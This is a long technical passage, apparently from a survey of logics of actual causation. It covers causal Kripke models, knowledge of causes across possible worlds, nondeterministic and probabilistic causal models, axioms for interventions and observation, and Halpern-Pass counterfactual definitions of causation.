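In the robot example, the same command leads to the outcome at both worlds, but most knowledge of causes doesn't involve a shared event of this kind. Suppose Nora sees both children throw and sees Suzy's rock reach the bottle first, but doesn't know whether a streetlamp around the corner was on. We can represent this with two worlds, w₁ with the lamp on and w₂ with it off, each accessible from itself and from the other. Each world has its own copy of the rock-throwing equations, and no equation at one world mentions the other. Nora surely knows that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, since the lamp had no effect on it.

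The following calculation, worked out from the 2023 definitions, shows that □cause gives the opposite verdict. A cause has to consist of variables at named worlds, so the model contains two throws by Suzy:

| Candidate | Cause of BS = 1 at w₁? | Cause of BS = 1 at w₂? |
|---|---|---|
| (ST, w₁) = 1 | yes | no |
| (ST, w₂) = 1 | no | yes |
| both together | no | no |

Suzy's throw at w₁ satisfies AC1 at w₂, because a statement about a named world is true everywhere and the bottle shatters at w₂. It fails AC2 there because nothing at w₁ affects the bottle at w₂. Under the original and updated definitions, if some contingency keeps the bottle at w₂ from shattering when (ST, w₁) is 0, it does the same when (ST, w₁) is 1, which violates AC2(b). The modified definition lets us hold variables fixed only at their actual values, and the bottle at w₂ then shatters whether or not (ST, w₁) is 0. The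 two throws together fail AC3, since at each world one of them is enough. So under all three definitions □cause is false for every candidate.

The argument applies beyond the rock-throwing example. Whenever the equations at each world mention only that world, nothing can be a cause of the same plain outcome at two worlds. Anyone who considers more than one world possible then knows no causes, however trivial her uncertainty. The formula ◇cause((ST, w₁) = 1, BS = 1) remains true, since it requires the causal claim to hold at only one possible world.

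Naming the world of the outcome too would make knowledge too easy. The claim cause((ST, w₁) = 1, (BS, w₁) = 1) is true at both worlds, so it is also true with □ in front of it. Suppose that Billy's rock arrives first at w₂ and that Nora can't tell the two worlds apart. The claim about w₁ is still true at both worlds, so she would count as knowing it, although she doesn't know who broke the bottle because she doesn't know whether she is at w₁.

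The repair is to let the name change with the world. Nora knows at w that Suzy's throw caused the shattering if, for every world v accessible from w, cause((ST, v) = 1, (BS, v) = 1) is true. In the streetlamp model this amounts to

cause((ST, w₁) = 1, (BS, w₁) = 1) ∧ cause((ST, w₂) = 1, (BS, w₂) = 1)

which is true, as it should be. If Billy's rock arrives first at w₂, the second half is false and Nora no longer knows.

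The 2023 language can express this conjunction, but the modeller has to rewrite the conjunction whenever the accessible worlds change. Some hybrid logics have an operator, ↓v, that gives the name v to the current world. With it we could write □↓v.cause((ST, v) = 1, BS = 1) for any number of accessible worlds.

Some cases still need a fixed name. For the traveller who may be at B, C or D, the village's position at the world where she is at C is, at all three worlds, a cause of her walking east. So □cause is true of it without any repair, and she knows that it is one of her reasons.

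### Knowledge as truth throughout an epistemic state

An epistemic state K in Halpern and Pearl's sense avoids the indexing problem because each setting in K contains only one variable for Suzy's throw. An agent knows that ST = 1 is a cause of BS = 1 if it is a cause in every setting in K. The repaired formula gives the same result when the equations at each world contain only that world's variables. The variables at v then form an ordinary causal setting, and AC3 excludes variables at other worlds from any cause of what happens at v.

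Knowing that one of two events was the cause is weaker than knowing which. In K₂ = {u₁₁₁, u₁₁₂}, both children threw and either rock may have arrived first. "Suzy's throw was a cause or Billy's was" is true in both contexts, so the agent knows it, but she doesn't know which throw was a cause.

What an agent knows about causes can also depend on the definition of causation. Suppose she knows that lightning struck and somebody dropped a match, but not whether the wood was dry enough for either alone to start the fire or both were needed. Under the original and updated definitions, the lightning was a cause in both cases, so she knows that it was a cause. Under the modified definition, she knows only that it was either a cause or part of one.

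Logicians who work with the situation calculus, which describes histories as sequences of actions, also have to match up causes. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (2019) compares histories with the same actions, one for each way things may have been at the start. An agent knows the causes of an effect if the chain of causes in each of these histories corresponds to the chain in the actual one. This correspondence matches causes across histories, as the moving name does for Suzy's throw.

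### Sufficient causes in nearby contexts

The accessibility relation can also represent how easily things might have gone differently, as in the local version of sufficient cause. There the worlds are contexts, R links each context to the nearby ones, and □[X←x at every world]φ replaces SC3. The verdicts depend on which contexts the modeller counts as nearby. Let us try counting a context as nearby if it differs from the actual one in at most one exogenous fact. In the forest there are three such facts: whether lightning strikes, whether someone drops a match, and whether the wood is dry or wet. Dry wood needs only one source to burn and wet wood needs both. We make lightning strike in every nearby context and see whether the forest burns:

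| Nearby context | Actual: lightning, no match, dry | Actual: lightning, match, dry |
|---|---|---|
| No lightning | fire | fire |
| Match the other way | fire | fire |
| Wet wood | no fire | fire |

Under the local version of SC3, the lightning is a sufficient cause of the fire when somebody has also dropped a match, but not when nobody has. Under Halpern's original SC3, it is sufficient in neither case. The local version captures the difference in how secure the fire was. Preventing the fire despite the lightning would have taken only one change without the match, but two with it (wet wood and no match). If contexts with two differences also count as nearby, the lightning is not a sufficient cause in either case.

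The same formula gives different conditions depending on the relation R. If R links every context to every other, we get Halpern's SC3. If R links each context to those an agent can't rule out, we get EX1(b), which requires an explanation to guarantee the outcome. We can't replace this formula with □cause over nearby contexts, because lightning doesn't strike in some of them and so can't be a cause there. Ding and colleagues also suggested using several relations in one model. With one box for the contexts Nora can't rule out and another for nearby contexts, we could say that she knows the lightning was sufficient.

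### Equations with more than one possible outcome

The robot may be unpredictable because a hidden fault already determines how it will respond and the team doesn't know whether the fault is there, or because nothing determines its response in advance. The Kripke model fits the hidden fault, because the equations in each world fix one outcome. Halpern had likewise dealt with cases of this kind using probabilities over causal models.

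Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, allows an equation to have several possible outcomes. Halpern suggested this generalisation in 2000 and expected it to be straightforward, but he hadn't checked the details. In Beckers's example, an illness always kills untreated patients, while treated patients may or may not recover. If X = 1 means that a patient is treated and Y = 1 means that she recovers, then Y = 0 when X = 0, and Y ∈ {0, 1} when X = 1.

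If she was not treated and died, a deterministic model has to imply either that she would have recovered with treatment or that she would not have. Lewis had objected to the principle that one of these must be true, and Beckers avoided it by making two weaker claims true, that she might have recovered and that she might not have. He wrote ⟨X←1⟩(Y = 1) for "might", which requires Y = 1 in at least one solution, whereas [X←1](Y = 1) requires Y = 1 in every solution.

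To evaluate such claims, Beckers first wrote what actually happened into the equations, then made the intervention and looked at all the solutions. If a patient was treated (X = 1) and recovered (Y = 1), the equation for Y now gives only 1 when X = 1. The claim "if she had been treated, she would have recovered" is then true, as it should be, since both happened.

Fausto Barbero, a logician whose models inspired Beckers's, treats this last case differently. His counterfactuals keep the actual values only of variables that the intervention cannot affect, so treating the patient "again" might fail. Beckers replied that this is a prediction about another treatment, not a claim about the one she had. Barbero defended his version by arguing that only it preserves the predictive power of causal statements. Beckers's version seems better for actual causation, because the original and updated definitions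 require the outcome to hold when we set the cause to its actual value. On Barbero's version the outcome might not hold, and then the treatment would not count as a cause of the recovery.

We also learn less from experiments if the circumstances don't determine the outcome. Suppose two patients in identical circumstances get different drugs and neither recovers. In a deterministic model, the second patient's failure to recover shows that the first would not have recovered on the second drug either, but in a nondeterministic model the first patient might have recovered on it. Beckers pointed out that, once the context is known, deterministic models can't distinguish what happens after an intervention from what would have happened under one.

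### Actual causes in Beckers's models

Beckers used these models in his 2025 definition, which looks for dependence in simplified versions of a model. Draw an arrow to each variable from every variable in its equation. A simplification deletes some arrows, and a variable that loses an arrow can then take any value that it could have had for some value of the missing variable. His formal conditions amount to two limits on deletion:

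- Once we delete an arrow, no other path may lead from the one variable to the other.
- The variables that still have arrows to the affected variable must, at their actual values, guarantee its actual value.

The original model also counts, and dependence now means only that the outcome might have been different had X been different. For the rocks, we can check each arrow:

| Arrow | Can we delete it? | Reason |
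|---|---|---|
| BH to BS | yes | Suzy's hit guarantees the shattering |
| BT to BH | yes | Suzy's hit guarantees that Billy's rock misses its chance |
| SH to BH | no | Billy's throw alone doesn't settle whether his rock hits |
| ST to SH | no | nothing else guarantees that her rock hits |
| SH to BS | no | Billy's rock not hitting doesn't guarantee the shattering |

Deleting the arrow from BH to BS makes Suzy's throw a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because it affects the bottle only through BH. Deleting either permitted arrow cuts his throw off from the bottle, and with both arrows in place the bottle shatters whether or not Billy throws. The second limit is direct sufficiency, which comes from Beckers's 2021 definition and explains much of the agreement between the two.

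The limit on paths matters in a case where the 2021 and 2025 definitions disagree. Suppose Suzy doesn't throw, Billy breaks the bottle, and the model includes a variable for whether Suzy's aim is good. Her failure to throw becomes a cause of the shattering under the 2021 definition but not under the 2025 definition. Because her rock can affect the bottle both directly and by stopping Billy's rock, the 2025 definition keeps the direct arrow from her rock to the bottle, and the bottle then shatters whether or not she hits it.

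Beckers saw the result as a defence of the old idea that a cause is something without which the effect would have been different, provided we replace "would" with "might" and interpret "might" very broadly. Under his definition, not treating the patient caused her death, because she might have recovered with treatment. An alternative model has two worlds, one where the treatment would have worked and one where it would not, and an exogenous variable records the difference. Failing to treat her is then a but-for cause of her death at the first world and not a cause at the second, so in this model we can conclude only that the omission may have caused her death. Beckers's definition would still count the omission as a cause if the treatment worked in only one case in a thousand, which is a reason for concern about using the definition in court.

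*Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) raises a different objection, that it is unclear how to represent actions and change over time in Beckers's models. It uses the situation calculus instead.

### What probability adds

Ding and colleagues presented their probabilistic causal Kripke models at the LORI 2025 workshop on logic, rationality and interaction. The robot example shows why a modeller might want them. If the team assigns w₁ probability 0.99 and w₂ probability 0.01, the command may cause a malfunction and may complete the task. Both claims are also true if we swap the probabilities, but a sensible team would then decide differently.

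If we assign probabilities to the worlds, the probability that an event was a cause is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it was one. If the three contexts in K₁ = {u₁₁₁, u₁₁₂, u₁₀₁} are equally likely, Suzy's throw caused the shattering with probability 2/3 and Billy's with probability 1/3. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is a similar sum, but each world's probability is multiplied by the event's degree of responsibility in that world.

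Probability can also enter the causal laws themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, the central idea of probabilistic theories of causation is that causes change the probabilities of their effects. Fang's *On probabilistic reasoning of actual causation* reports that Luke Fenton-Glynn extended one of the Halpern-Pearl definitions to probabilistic causation, using the principle that a cause raises the probability of its effect.

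Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery from 0.5 to 0.9, and a patient takes it and recovers. On the simplest version of the principle that causes raise the probability of their effects, the drug was a cause. If each patient's response is fixed in advance, we can instead ask how likely it is that she would not have recovered without the drug. Between 40% and 50% of patients recover with the drug but not without it, depending on how many the drug harms. Since 90% recover with it, the probability is between 4/9 and 5/9. Beckers's probabilistic models give exactly 1/2 because they assume that her recovery with the drug is independent of whether she would have recovered without it. This assumption is doubtful if some patients are healthier than others, unless the model includes a variable for health.

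A model that records only which outcomes are possible can't show that the drug does anything. Patients may or may not recover whether or not they take it, so the equation allows both outcomes either way. The same is true of a useless sugar pill. In Beckers's nondeterministic models, the pill would count as a cause of recovery if the modeller drew an arrow from it to recovery, because without the pill the patient might not have recovered. Without the arrow, it would not be a cause. Recovery rates give the modeller a reason to draw the arrow for the drug and leave it out for the pill.

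Still, a modeller may have no probabilities to use. Barbero (2026), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, gave the example of a law that a cannonball fired at a certain angle will land within a certain range. We can rely on this law without knowing how likely each landing point is. He noted that in some cases it may be mathematically impossible to assign a probability distribution. He therefore regarded probabilistic laws as a special case of laws that allow more than one outcome.

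## Which rules of reasoning combine knowledge with intervention?

Some claims about interventions are true in every causal model, so people who know only part of a model can still rely on them. Halpern gave a short list of axioms from which all such claims about acyclic models follow, and Ding and colleagues extended it to causal Kripke models. If the box operator stands for knowledge, one of their axioms implies that nobody learns anything just by intervening. Other logicians have dealt with this by adding observation to their logics.

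### Axioms for interventions

Halpern assumed that a model has finitely many variables, each with finitely many values. Besides the laws of propositional logic, his list contains these axioms:

- Effectiveness: [X←x, W←w](X = x). A variable has whatever value we set it to.
- Uniqueness: if [Y←y](X = x), then not [Y←y](X = x′) for any other value x′. An acyclic model never has two solutions in the same context.
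- Definiteness: under any intervention, X has one of its possible values. An acyclic model always has a solution.
- Composition: if [Y←y](W = w) and [Y←y](X = x), then [Y←y, W←w](X = x). Setting W to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.
- Acyclicity: if X₀ affects X₁, X₁ affects X₂, and so on up to Xₖ, then Xₖ does not affect X₀. One variable affects another if changing it can change the other while we hold the remaining variables fixed at some values.
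- Distribution: [Y←y]¬φ is equivalent to ¬[Y←y]φ, and [Y←y](φ ∧ ψ) to [Y←y]φ ∧ [Y←y]ψ. There is only one solution to check, and either φ or ¬φ holds in it.

In the story in which Billy waits, for example, he throws and the window breaks, both under [ST←0], so by composition the window also breaks under [ST←0, BT←1]. Composition is also why the modified definition needs no sufficiency condition.

The rule that intervention distributes over "not" depends on the equations being deterministic. In Beckers's nondeterministic models, it can be false that a patient would recover if treated and also false that she would not recover if treated.

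Barbero and colleagues also list a reversibility axiom. If holding Z at z would give W the value w, and holding W at w would give Z the value z, then W has the value w when we hold neither. Acyclic models satisfy this axiom because at least one of the variables has no influence on the other. If Z does not influence W, then W is w whether or not we hold Z. If W does not influence Z, then Z is z anyway, and holding it there changes nothing. Cyclic models can violate the axiom. For example, the equation g = ◇g at two worlds that are accessible only from each other has two solutions, and reversibility would require g to be both 0 and 1.

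### Axioms for the box

In a causal Kripke model, Halpern's axioms apply to world-indexed variables such as (X, w). All of them except acyclicity also apply to a plain X, which takes its value at the world where we judge the formula. Acyclicity is the exception because interventions can set only variables with a named world. Ding and colleagues added these rules:

- K: if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ. If φ → ψ and φ are both true at every accessible world, so is ψ.
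- Necessitation: if the axioms prove φ, they also prove □φ. A provable formula is true at every world, and therefore at every accessible one.
- Commuting with □: [Y←y]□φ is equivalent to □[Y←y]φ. To check either side, we make the same intervention and look at φ at the same worlds.
- Commuting with ◇: [Y←y]◇φ is equivalent to ◇[Y←y]φ, for the same reason.
- Named worlds: if [Y←y]((X, w) = x), then □[Y←y]((X, w) = x). The value of X at a named world is the same wherever we judge it.

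Necessitation applies only to theorems. "It is dry" is true at some worlds but not provable, so we cannot use necessitation to infer "Nora knows that it is dry" from it. But together with K, necessitation implies that everybody knows every theorem and every consequence of what they know. Halpern had to drop this idealisation to explain mathematical facts.

The axiom about named worlds also looks strange if the box means knowledge. In the basement example, Nora knows that it rains at w₁ because w₁ is by definition one of the rainy worlds, but she doesn't know whether she is in w₁.

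The ◇ version of the commuting axiom is redundant. Since ◇φ means ¬□¬φ, we can derive it by moving the intervention past the outer ¬, the □ and the inner ¬ in turn. The listed axioms do not imply □φ → φ, because R can also represent future options, for which this fails. If □ represents knowledge, we can add □φ → φ as an axiom and require R to be reflexive. Interventions never change R, so it stays reflexive.

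### What the axioms can prove

The axioms are sound, so whatever they prove is true at every world of every acyclic causal Kripke model. The commuting axiom, which makes [Y←y]□φ and □[Y←y]φ equivalent, is the most likely to raise doubts, but reducing the Kripke model to an ordinary causal model shows that it holds. The reduction turns □φ at w into the conjunction of φᵛ over the worlds v accessible from w. [Y←y]□φ then becomes an intervention applied to a conjunction, and □[Y←y]φ becomes a conjunction of formulas with the intervention applied to each. These are equivalent because interventions distribute over conjunction.

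The axioms are also weakly complete, which means that they prove every formula that is true at all worlds of all such models. Strong completeness would require that whenever a set of premises, even an infinite one, guarantees a conclusion, the conclusion can be proved from those premises. Ding and colleagues noted that strong completeness is impossible here, because their language has infinitely many names for worlds, while each model is finite and models can be of any size.

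An example shows how strong completeness fails. Let X be a variable with the values 0 and 1, and take these premises for the names w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on without end:

- (X, wᵢ) = 0 for every i.
- [(X, wᵢ)←1]((X, wⱼ) = 0) for every i and every j other than i.

The premises with interventions force wᵢ and wⱼ to be different worlds, since otherwise setting X to 1 at one would set it to 1 at the other. Together the premises require infinitely many worlds. Every model is finite, so no model satisfies them all, and they entail every conclusion, including contradictions. But a proof can use only finitely many premises, and any finite set of them is true in a large enough model, so by soundness there is no proof of a contradiction from them.

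To prove weak completeness, Ding and colleagues took a formula that the axioms can't refute and built a finite model in which it is true somewhere. This is enough, because if a formula is not provable, its negation is not refutable, and a model of the negation shows that the formula is not always true. The construction runs as follows:

1. Extend the formula to a maximal consistent set, which is as full a description of one world as the axioms allow, using only the world names that occur in the formula.
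2. Use distribution and the commuting axioms to move every intervention inwards until it stands directly in front of a statement such as X = x.
3. Ignore the boxes and diamonds, and treat (X, w) and (X, w′) as unrelated variables. Halpern's completeness theorem then supplies ordinary structural equations that fit the description.
4. Make one world for each name w, at which X has the value that the equations give to (X, w).
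5. Add a world for every other maximal consistent set that agrees with the original one about the named worlds. Merge sets that agree on the finitely many formulas that matter, so that the model stays finite.
6. Make world v accessible from world w when everything true at v is possible according to the description of w. Then check that each formula that matters is true at exactly the worlds whose descriptions contain it.

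The last check needs the axiom about named worlds. If ◇σ is true at a world, there must be an accessible world where σ is true and the facts about every named world are unchanged. Without the axiom, a description could make σ possible only together with different facts about w₁, and then no single model could contain the two worlds.

### Acting without looking

Suppose Nora has a lamp that lights exactly when she presses a button and a switch is on, so L = B ∧ S. She knows this equation and has not pressed the button. The switch is on, but she can't see it. She therefore considers two worlds possible, one with the switch on and one with it off. In both, B = 0 and L = 0.

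Now she presses the button. We represent this by setting B to 1 at both worlds, so she knows she has pressed it. By the commuting axiom, [B←1]□(S = 1) is equivalent to □[B←1](S = 1). The button doesn't affect the switch, so this reduces to □(S = 1), which is false, and she has learned nothing about the switch.

The axiom also implies, more oddly, that after pressing the button she knows the lamp is on only if she knew beforehand that pressing the button would turn it on. This again requires her to know about the switch. She doesn't, so she doesn't know that the lamp is on even though it is shining in front of her. In general, under the axiom, an agent who could not have predicted the result of an action doesn't know the result afterwards.

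An intervention changes the facts at each world but not which worlds the agent considers possible. In *Observing interventions* (2023), Barbero, Schulz, Velázquez-Quesada and Xie compared such an agent to someone who only thinks about doing an experiment. That seems right, so the commuting axiom suits thought experiments but not real ones.

The axiom doesn't imply that knowledge survives an intervention. *A Rule-based Modal Framework for Causal Reasoning* (Lorini, 2026) gives an example in which the box stands for causal necessity, or truth in every state that obeys the current causal laws. Hot weather makes a person drink a lot and sweat a lot, and nothing else causes either. It is then necessary that if he drinks a lot, he sweats a lot. But this is no longer necessary if he starts drinking a lot on cool days too.

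The commuting axiom lets us move an intervention past the box but not remove it, so intervening can still make a boxed formula false. In a causal Kripke model with a hot world and a cool one, □(drinks → sweats) is true, but it becomes false when we make him drink at both worlds. The formula with the intervention inside the box is also false, because he would drink without sweating at the cool world.

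### Watching the result

Barbero and colleagues had already treated observation as a separate step that removes possibilities. They wrote [α!]φ to mean that, if α is true, φ is true after the agent discards every assignment in which α is false. If Nora presses the button and then observes that the lamp is lit, only the assignment with the switch on remains, so [B←1][L = 1!]□(S = 1) is true.

The axioms let us rewrite any formula as an equivalent one without observations. For example, if α is true, an agent knows φ after observing α exactly when she knew beforehand that, if α is true, φ would be true after the observation. So the observation operator adds no expressive power, but it makes claims about learning much easier to write.

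*Observing interventions* builds the watching into the intervention itself. The modeller lists the variables that the agent can observe, and after an intervention she keeps only the assignments that agree with the actual one on those variables. The lamp then behaves as it should:

| What happens | Possibilities that remain | Does Nora know that the switch is on? |
|---|---|---|
| She presses the button, with a cover over the lamp | switch on, lamp lit; switch off, lamp dark | no |
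| She presses the button and watches the lamp | switch on, lamp lit | yes |
| She watches the lamp without pressing | switch on, lamp dark; switch off, lamp dark | no |
| Somebody wires the lamp to stay lit, and she watches it | switch on, lamp lit; switch off, lamp lit | no |

The last row again shows the difference between an intervention and an observation. Nora can learn about the switch from seeing the lamp lit only if the lamp still depends on the switch. In that row she knows about the rewiring, because this framework assumes that the agent knows about every intervention.

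Only one direction of the commuting axiom still holds. If Nora knows beforehand that an intervention would make φ true, she knows φ after it. The converse fails because she can learn something new by observing the intervention's effects. The rule that replaces it accounts for this learning. After an intervention, Nora knows φ if and only if she would have known beforehand that the intervention makes φ true, had she been told how the observable variables would respond to it.

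So Nora would have learned as much about the switch if a reliable friend had told her, "If you pressed the button, the lamp would light." In a similar case from the paper, Sarah hears that her new flashlight would not light if she pressed its button, and concludes that the batteries are empty.

Both conclusions depend on knowing the equations. If Nora thought the lamp might work without the switch, she could press the button, see the light and still not know whether the switch was on. *Observing interventions* includes this assumption as an axiom: if holding all the other variables at certain values gives Y the value y, the agent knows that it does. The 2020 list by Barbero and colleagues lacked this axiom, and the axioms on it don't imply it, since they are all also true of an agent who is unsure of the equations. So some statements that are true in the 2020 models can't be proved from the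 2020 list, a gap that the later list fixes.

Causal Kripke models don't obey this axiom, because their equations can differ from world to world. They can therefore represent somebody who doesn't know the causal laws, unlike the epistemic causal models of 2020 and 2023. Barbero and his co-authors acknowledged that finding out causal laws is an important function of experiments, but left it to future work.

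Their later axioms are strongly complete when there are finitely many variables with finitely many values, because there are then only finitely many models. If no model satisfies an infinite set of premises, then for each model and each choice of actual assignment we can pick a premise that fails there. These finitely many premises cannot all be true together.

A causal Kripke model can represent watching if we use a variable for accessibility, as we did for the pawn in the chess example. Let w₁ be the actual world, with the switch on, and w₂ the world with the switch off. A variable P stands for the press and sets the button at both worlds. Let A = 1 if the lamp looks the same at both worlds, and let k, for "Nora knows that the switch is on", be

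k = (S, w₁) ∧ (A = 0 ∨ (S, w₂) = 1)

If she presses, the lamp is lit at w₁ and dark at w₂, so A = 0 and k = 1. If she doesn't, the lamp is dark at both, so A = 1 and k = 0. The press is therefore a but-for cause of her knowing about the switch. If the lamp is covered, A = 1 whether or not she presses, so the press doesn't cause her to know about the switch.

### Ranked possibilities

An agent in these models can't be wrong about anything she knows, and she treats all the possibilities alike. *A Qualitative Logical Analysis of Probabilistic Causal Models* (Xie, 2022) replaces the set of possibilities with a plausibility ranking of all the value assignments that fit the equations. The agent believes φ if φ is true in all the most plausible assignments, and believes φ conditional on ψ if φ is true in all the most plausible of the assignments where ψ is true. Xie took this idea from Baltag and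 Smets, who used it to represent the claim that φ has probability 1 given ψ without using any other numbers.

Suppose Nora thinks it more plausible that the switch is off than on. An intervention changes the values in each assignment but not the assignment's rank, so she would expect the lamp to stay dark if she pressed the button. Conditional on the lamp being lit, she would believe that the switch was on. Her ranking already determines what she would believe on seeing the lamp lit or dark, even though her present belief about the switch is false.

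Xie noted that if an agent believes that an intervention would make φ true, then she believes φ after the intervention. The converse also holds, because the most plausible assignments after the intervention are the most plausible ones from before it, as altered by the intervention. So belief commutes with intervention, as knowledge does when there is no observation, and in both cases the agent learns nothing from the intervention alone.

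Xie also showed that beliefs based on an arbitrary ranking can conflict with the causal structure. Suppose John will probably oversleep if he doesn't set an alarm, and will probably miss his flight if he oversleeps or there is a traffic jam. Once we know that he got up on time, whether he set the alarm should not affect whether we expect him to miss the flight, but under some rankings it does.

Xie required the exogenous variables to be independent, so that the relative plausibility of two values of one variable doesn't depend on the values of the others. This rules out the unreasonable beliefs about John. Independence is also an assumption about the world, so a modeller who suspects that a storm might both keep John in bed and block the road would need to add a variable for the storm. Xie left the axioms for this logic as an open question.

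### Do these logics define actual causes?

None of the axioms so far mentions actual causes. They are about interventions, and a logic of interventions can be complete without having a word for "cause". But if there are finitely many variables with finitely many values, we can write each Halpern-Pearl definition as a formula. Under the modified definition, a single event X = x is a cause of φ exactly when this is true:

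X = x ∧ φ ∧ ⋁ (W = w ∧ [X←x′, W←w]¬φ)

The disjunction ⋁ ranges over all choices of endogenous variables W, values w for them, and alternative values x′ for X. The part W = w ensures we freeze variables only at their actual values. AC3 holds automatically for a single event.

A logic with interventions and finitely many variables can therefore express actual causation even if its designers did not define it. *Observing interventions* only suggests that its framework might help formalise such definitions, while Ding and colleagues define "cause" as an abbreviation. Either way, the laws of causes follow from the axioms for interventions. For example, the formula above implies φ, so by necessitation and K, anyone who knows that X = x caused φ also knows that φ happened.

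In causal Kripke models, the abbreviation stands for a different formula for each set of worlds. A formula that names three worlds can't cover a contingency at a fourth, and the language has no way to set a variable at every world without naming them all. Epistemic causal models avoid this problem because every possibility contains the same variables. In these models, putting □ in front of the formula gives the right verdict when Nora sees Suzy break the bottle but doesn't know about the streetlamp.

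The languages also differ in whether they allow one intervention inside another. We need this to state what would have caused something if things had been different, because the formula for a cause itself contains interventions. The languages of Barbero and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both exclude it. The rule that suits the robot's team concerns what would be a possible cause of a malfunction if they sent the command, so strictly speaking it cannot be expressed in Ding and colleagues' language, although its truth conditions are clear enough.

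*Observing interventions* allows such formulas and has an axiom that a later intervention overrides an earlier one on the same variable. We can then write [B←1]□cause(S = 1, L = 1), which means that if Nora pressed the button, she would know that the switch was a cause of the lamp being lit. If S is an endogenous variable, the formula is true when she watches the lamp and false when the lamp is covered.

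### Causes in a history of actions

*Knowing Why* (Khan and Lespérance, 2021) starts from causes instead of interventions. It uses the situation calculus and adapts a definition of causes by Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski that involves no contingencies. The primary cause of an effect is the action that made it true, provided the effect stayed true afterwards. An action that made the primary cause possible, or made it have this effect, is a cause too, and we repeat this step for each new cause until we find no more.

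In their main example, an agent is holding a block. She drops it, quenches it (cools it quickly, which makes it fragile), quenches another block, picks up the first one and drops it again. At the end it is broken. A fragile block breaks when she drops it. This one was not fragile at the start, but she doesn't know that.

| Action | Cause if not fragile at the start | Cause if fragile at the start | What she knows |
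|---|---|---|---|
| drops the block (time 0) | yes | yes | it was a cause |
| quenches it (time 1) | yes | no | unsure |
| quenches the other block (time 2) | no | no | it was not a cause |
| picks up the first block (time 3) | yes | no | unsure |
| drops it again (time 4) | yes | no | unsure |

The times identify the same action in different possible histories, so there is no problem of matching causes across worlds. If an agent knows that the block was fragile at the start if and only if it is made of glass, she can test whether it is glass, and she then knows all the causes. More generally, Khan and Lespérance proved that testing whether a statement is true reveals the causes if all the histories that agree with the actual one about that statement have the same causes. She then knows whether an action was a cause for as long as she knows that the effect holds.

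The table counts the first drop as a cause if the block was not fragile at the start, but this entry is doubtful. The drop counts only because she could not have picked the block up while already holding it. If she had not dropped it, she would have been holding it all along, and the last drop would still have broken it. In a structural-equation model with variables for her actions and for whether she is holding the block, the first drop is not a cause under the updated or the modified definition. Under those definitions, she would know only that one of her two drops broke the block, not which one.

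Knowledge is part of the history, so it can also be an effect or an intermediate step towards one. In another of their examples, a thief goes to a bank, waits in the queue, peeks at a customer's PIN, steals the card, drinks a coffee and withdraws $500. Peeking is a cause of the thief having the money, because nobody can withdraw it without knowing the PIN. Waiting in the queue and drinking the coffee are not causes. Ordinary causal models can give the same result, but only if the modeller adds a variable for knowing the PIN and an equation linking it to the peeking.

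*Reasoning About Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) extends this approach to actions whose outcomes depend on unpredictable reactions from the environment. An agent can then lose knowledge by acting. If dropping a block only sometimes breaks it, an agent who knew her block was intact no longer knows this after she drops it. If she drops it several times without looking and then finds it broken, she doesn't know which drop caused the break. She would have known if she had checked the block after each drop.

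## Can actual causation be defined without structural equations?

The Halpern-Pearl definitions use structural equations to work out what would have happened if something had been different. Halpern and Pass reasoned that any theory of counterfactuals could do this, including Lewis's, which has no equations or interventions. They rewrote the modified Halpern-Pearl definition so that it mentions only facts and counterfactuals. A cause can then be anything the chosen theory lets us suppose false, including a belief or an "or" statement, which an ordinary intervention cannot set.

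### Closest worlds

A Lewis-style counterfactual structure contains a finite set of worlds, the facts at each world and, for every world s, an ordering of the worlds by closeness to s. Each world is closer to itself than any other world is. We write A > B for "if A were true, B would be true". A > B holds at s if B is true at all the closest worlds to s where A is true. If A is true nowhere, A > B holds automatically.

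*From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern 2011) shows how an ordering of worlds by closeness can replace structural equations. The forest fire example has eight worlds, one for each combination of lightning, match and fire, and all three occur in the actual world. If the fire needs both sources, the closest world without the match has lightning and no fire. If either is enough, the closest world without the match has lightning and a fire. Halpern proved that every acyclic causal model has a matching structure, in which every claim about interventions has the same truth value as in the model. To build it, we solve the altered equations for each intervention and make the solution the closest world where the intervened variables have their new values.

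The converse fails, because an arbitrary order of worlds need not match any equations. In Halpern's example, three variables are all 0 at the actual world. The next closest world is (1, 0, 0), followed by (1, 1, 1). If X₁ and X₂ were 1, X₃ would be 1, and if X₁ and X₃ were 1, X₂ would be 1. But if we suppose only that X₁ is 1, the other two stay at 0. This violates reversibility, which every acyclic causal model satisfies. Lewis's theory therefore allows patterns of dependence that structural equations rule out, and a definition of causation stated in his terms must handle them.

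### The definition

Halpern and Pass counted A as a cause of B at a world s if three conditions hold:

- AC1′: A and B are both true at s.
- AC2′: there is a permitted fact C such that C is true at s and so is (¬A ∧ C) > ¬B.
- AC3′: A is minimal, so no weaker permitted statement A′, which A implies but which does not imply A, also satisfies AC2′.

So A is a but-for cause of B, given C. In the rock-throwing example, let A be Suzy's throw, B the bottle shattering, and C the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit, the bottle would not have shattered. Holding C fixed corresponds to freezing variables in the modified definition.

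Halpern and Pass also used C to separate the paths through which a cause has its effect. Suppose an applicant's gender affects a loan decision through salary and through the bank's view of the applicant's reliability. Someone who considers salary a legitimate factor can put the bank's actual view into C. The test then shows whether gender made a difference through salary.

Halpern and Pass proved two theorems that connect this definition to the modified one. In causal models, the two definitions agree if the permitted facts are events and conjunctions of events. Stating this theorem requires a meaning for "if X were not x", since an intervention has to give X a particular value. Pearl (2017) noted in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* that the structural reading excludes suppositions such as "had X been x₁ or x₂". Halpern and Pass counted a counterfactual beginning "if X were not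 x" as true if some suitable choice of values makes it true. This is an odd account of "if", because when X can be 0, 1 or 2 and Y copies X, both "if X were not 0, Y would be 1" and "if X were not 0, Y would be 2" are true. But it suits the modified definition, which also requires only some alternative value.

The other theorem concerns Lewis structures that match an acyclic causal model. Such a structure agrees with the equations, contains a world for every combination of values, and keeps the exogenous variables at their actual values unless we explicitly suppose otherwise. The definitions agree here too, but C may also include a statement of the form "X is x or x*", where x is the actual value of the cause and x* an alternative.

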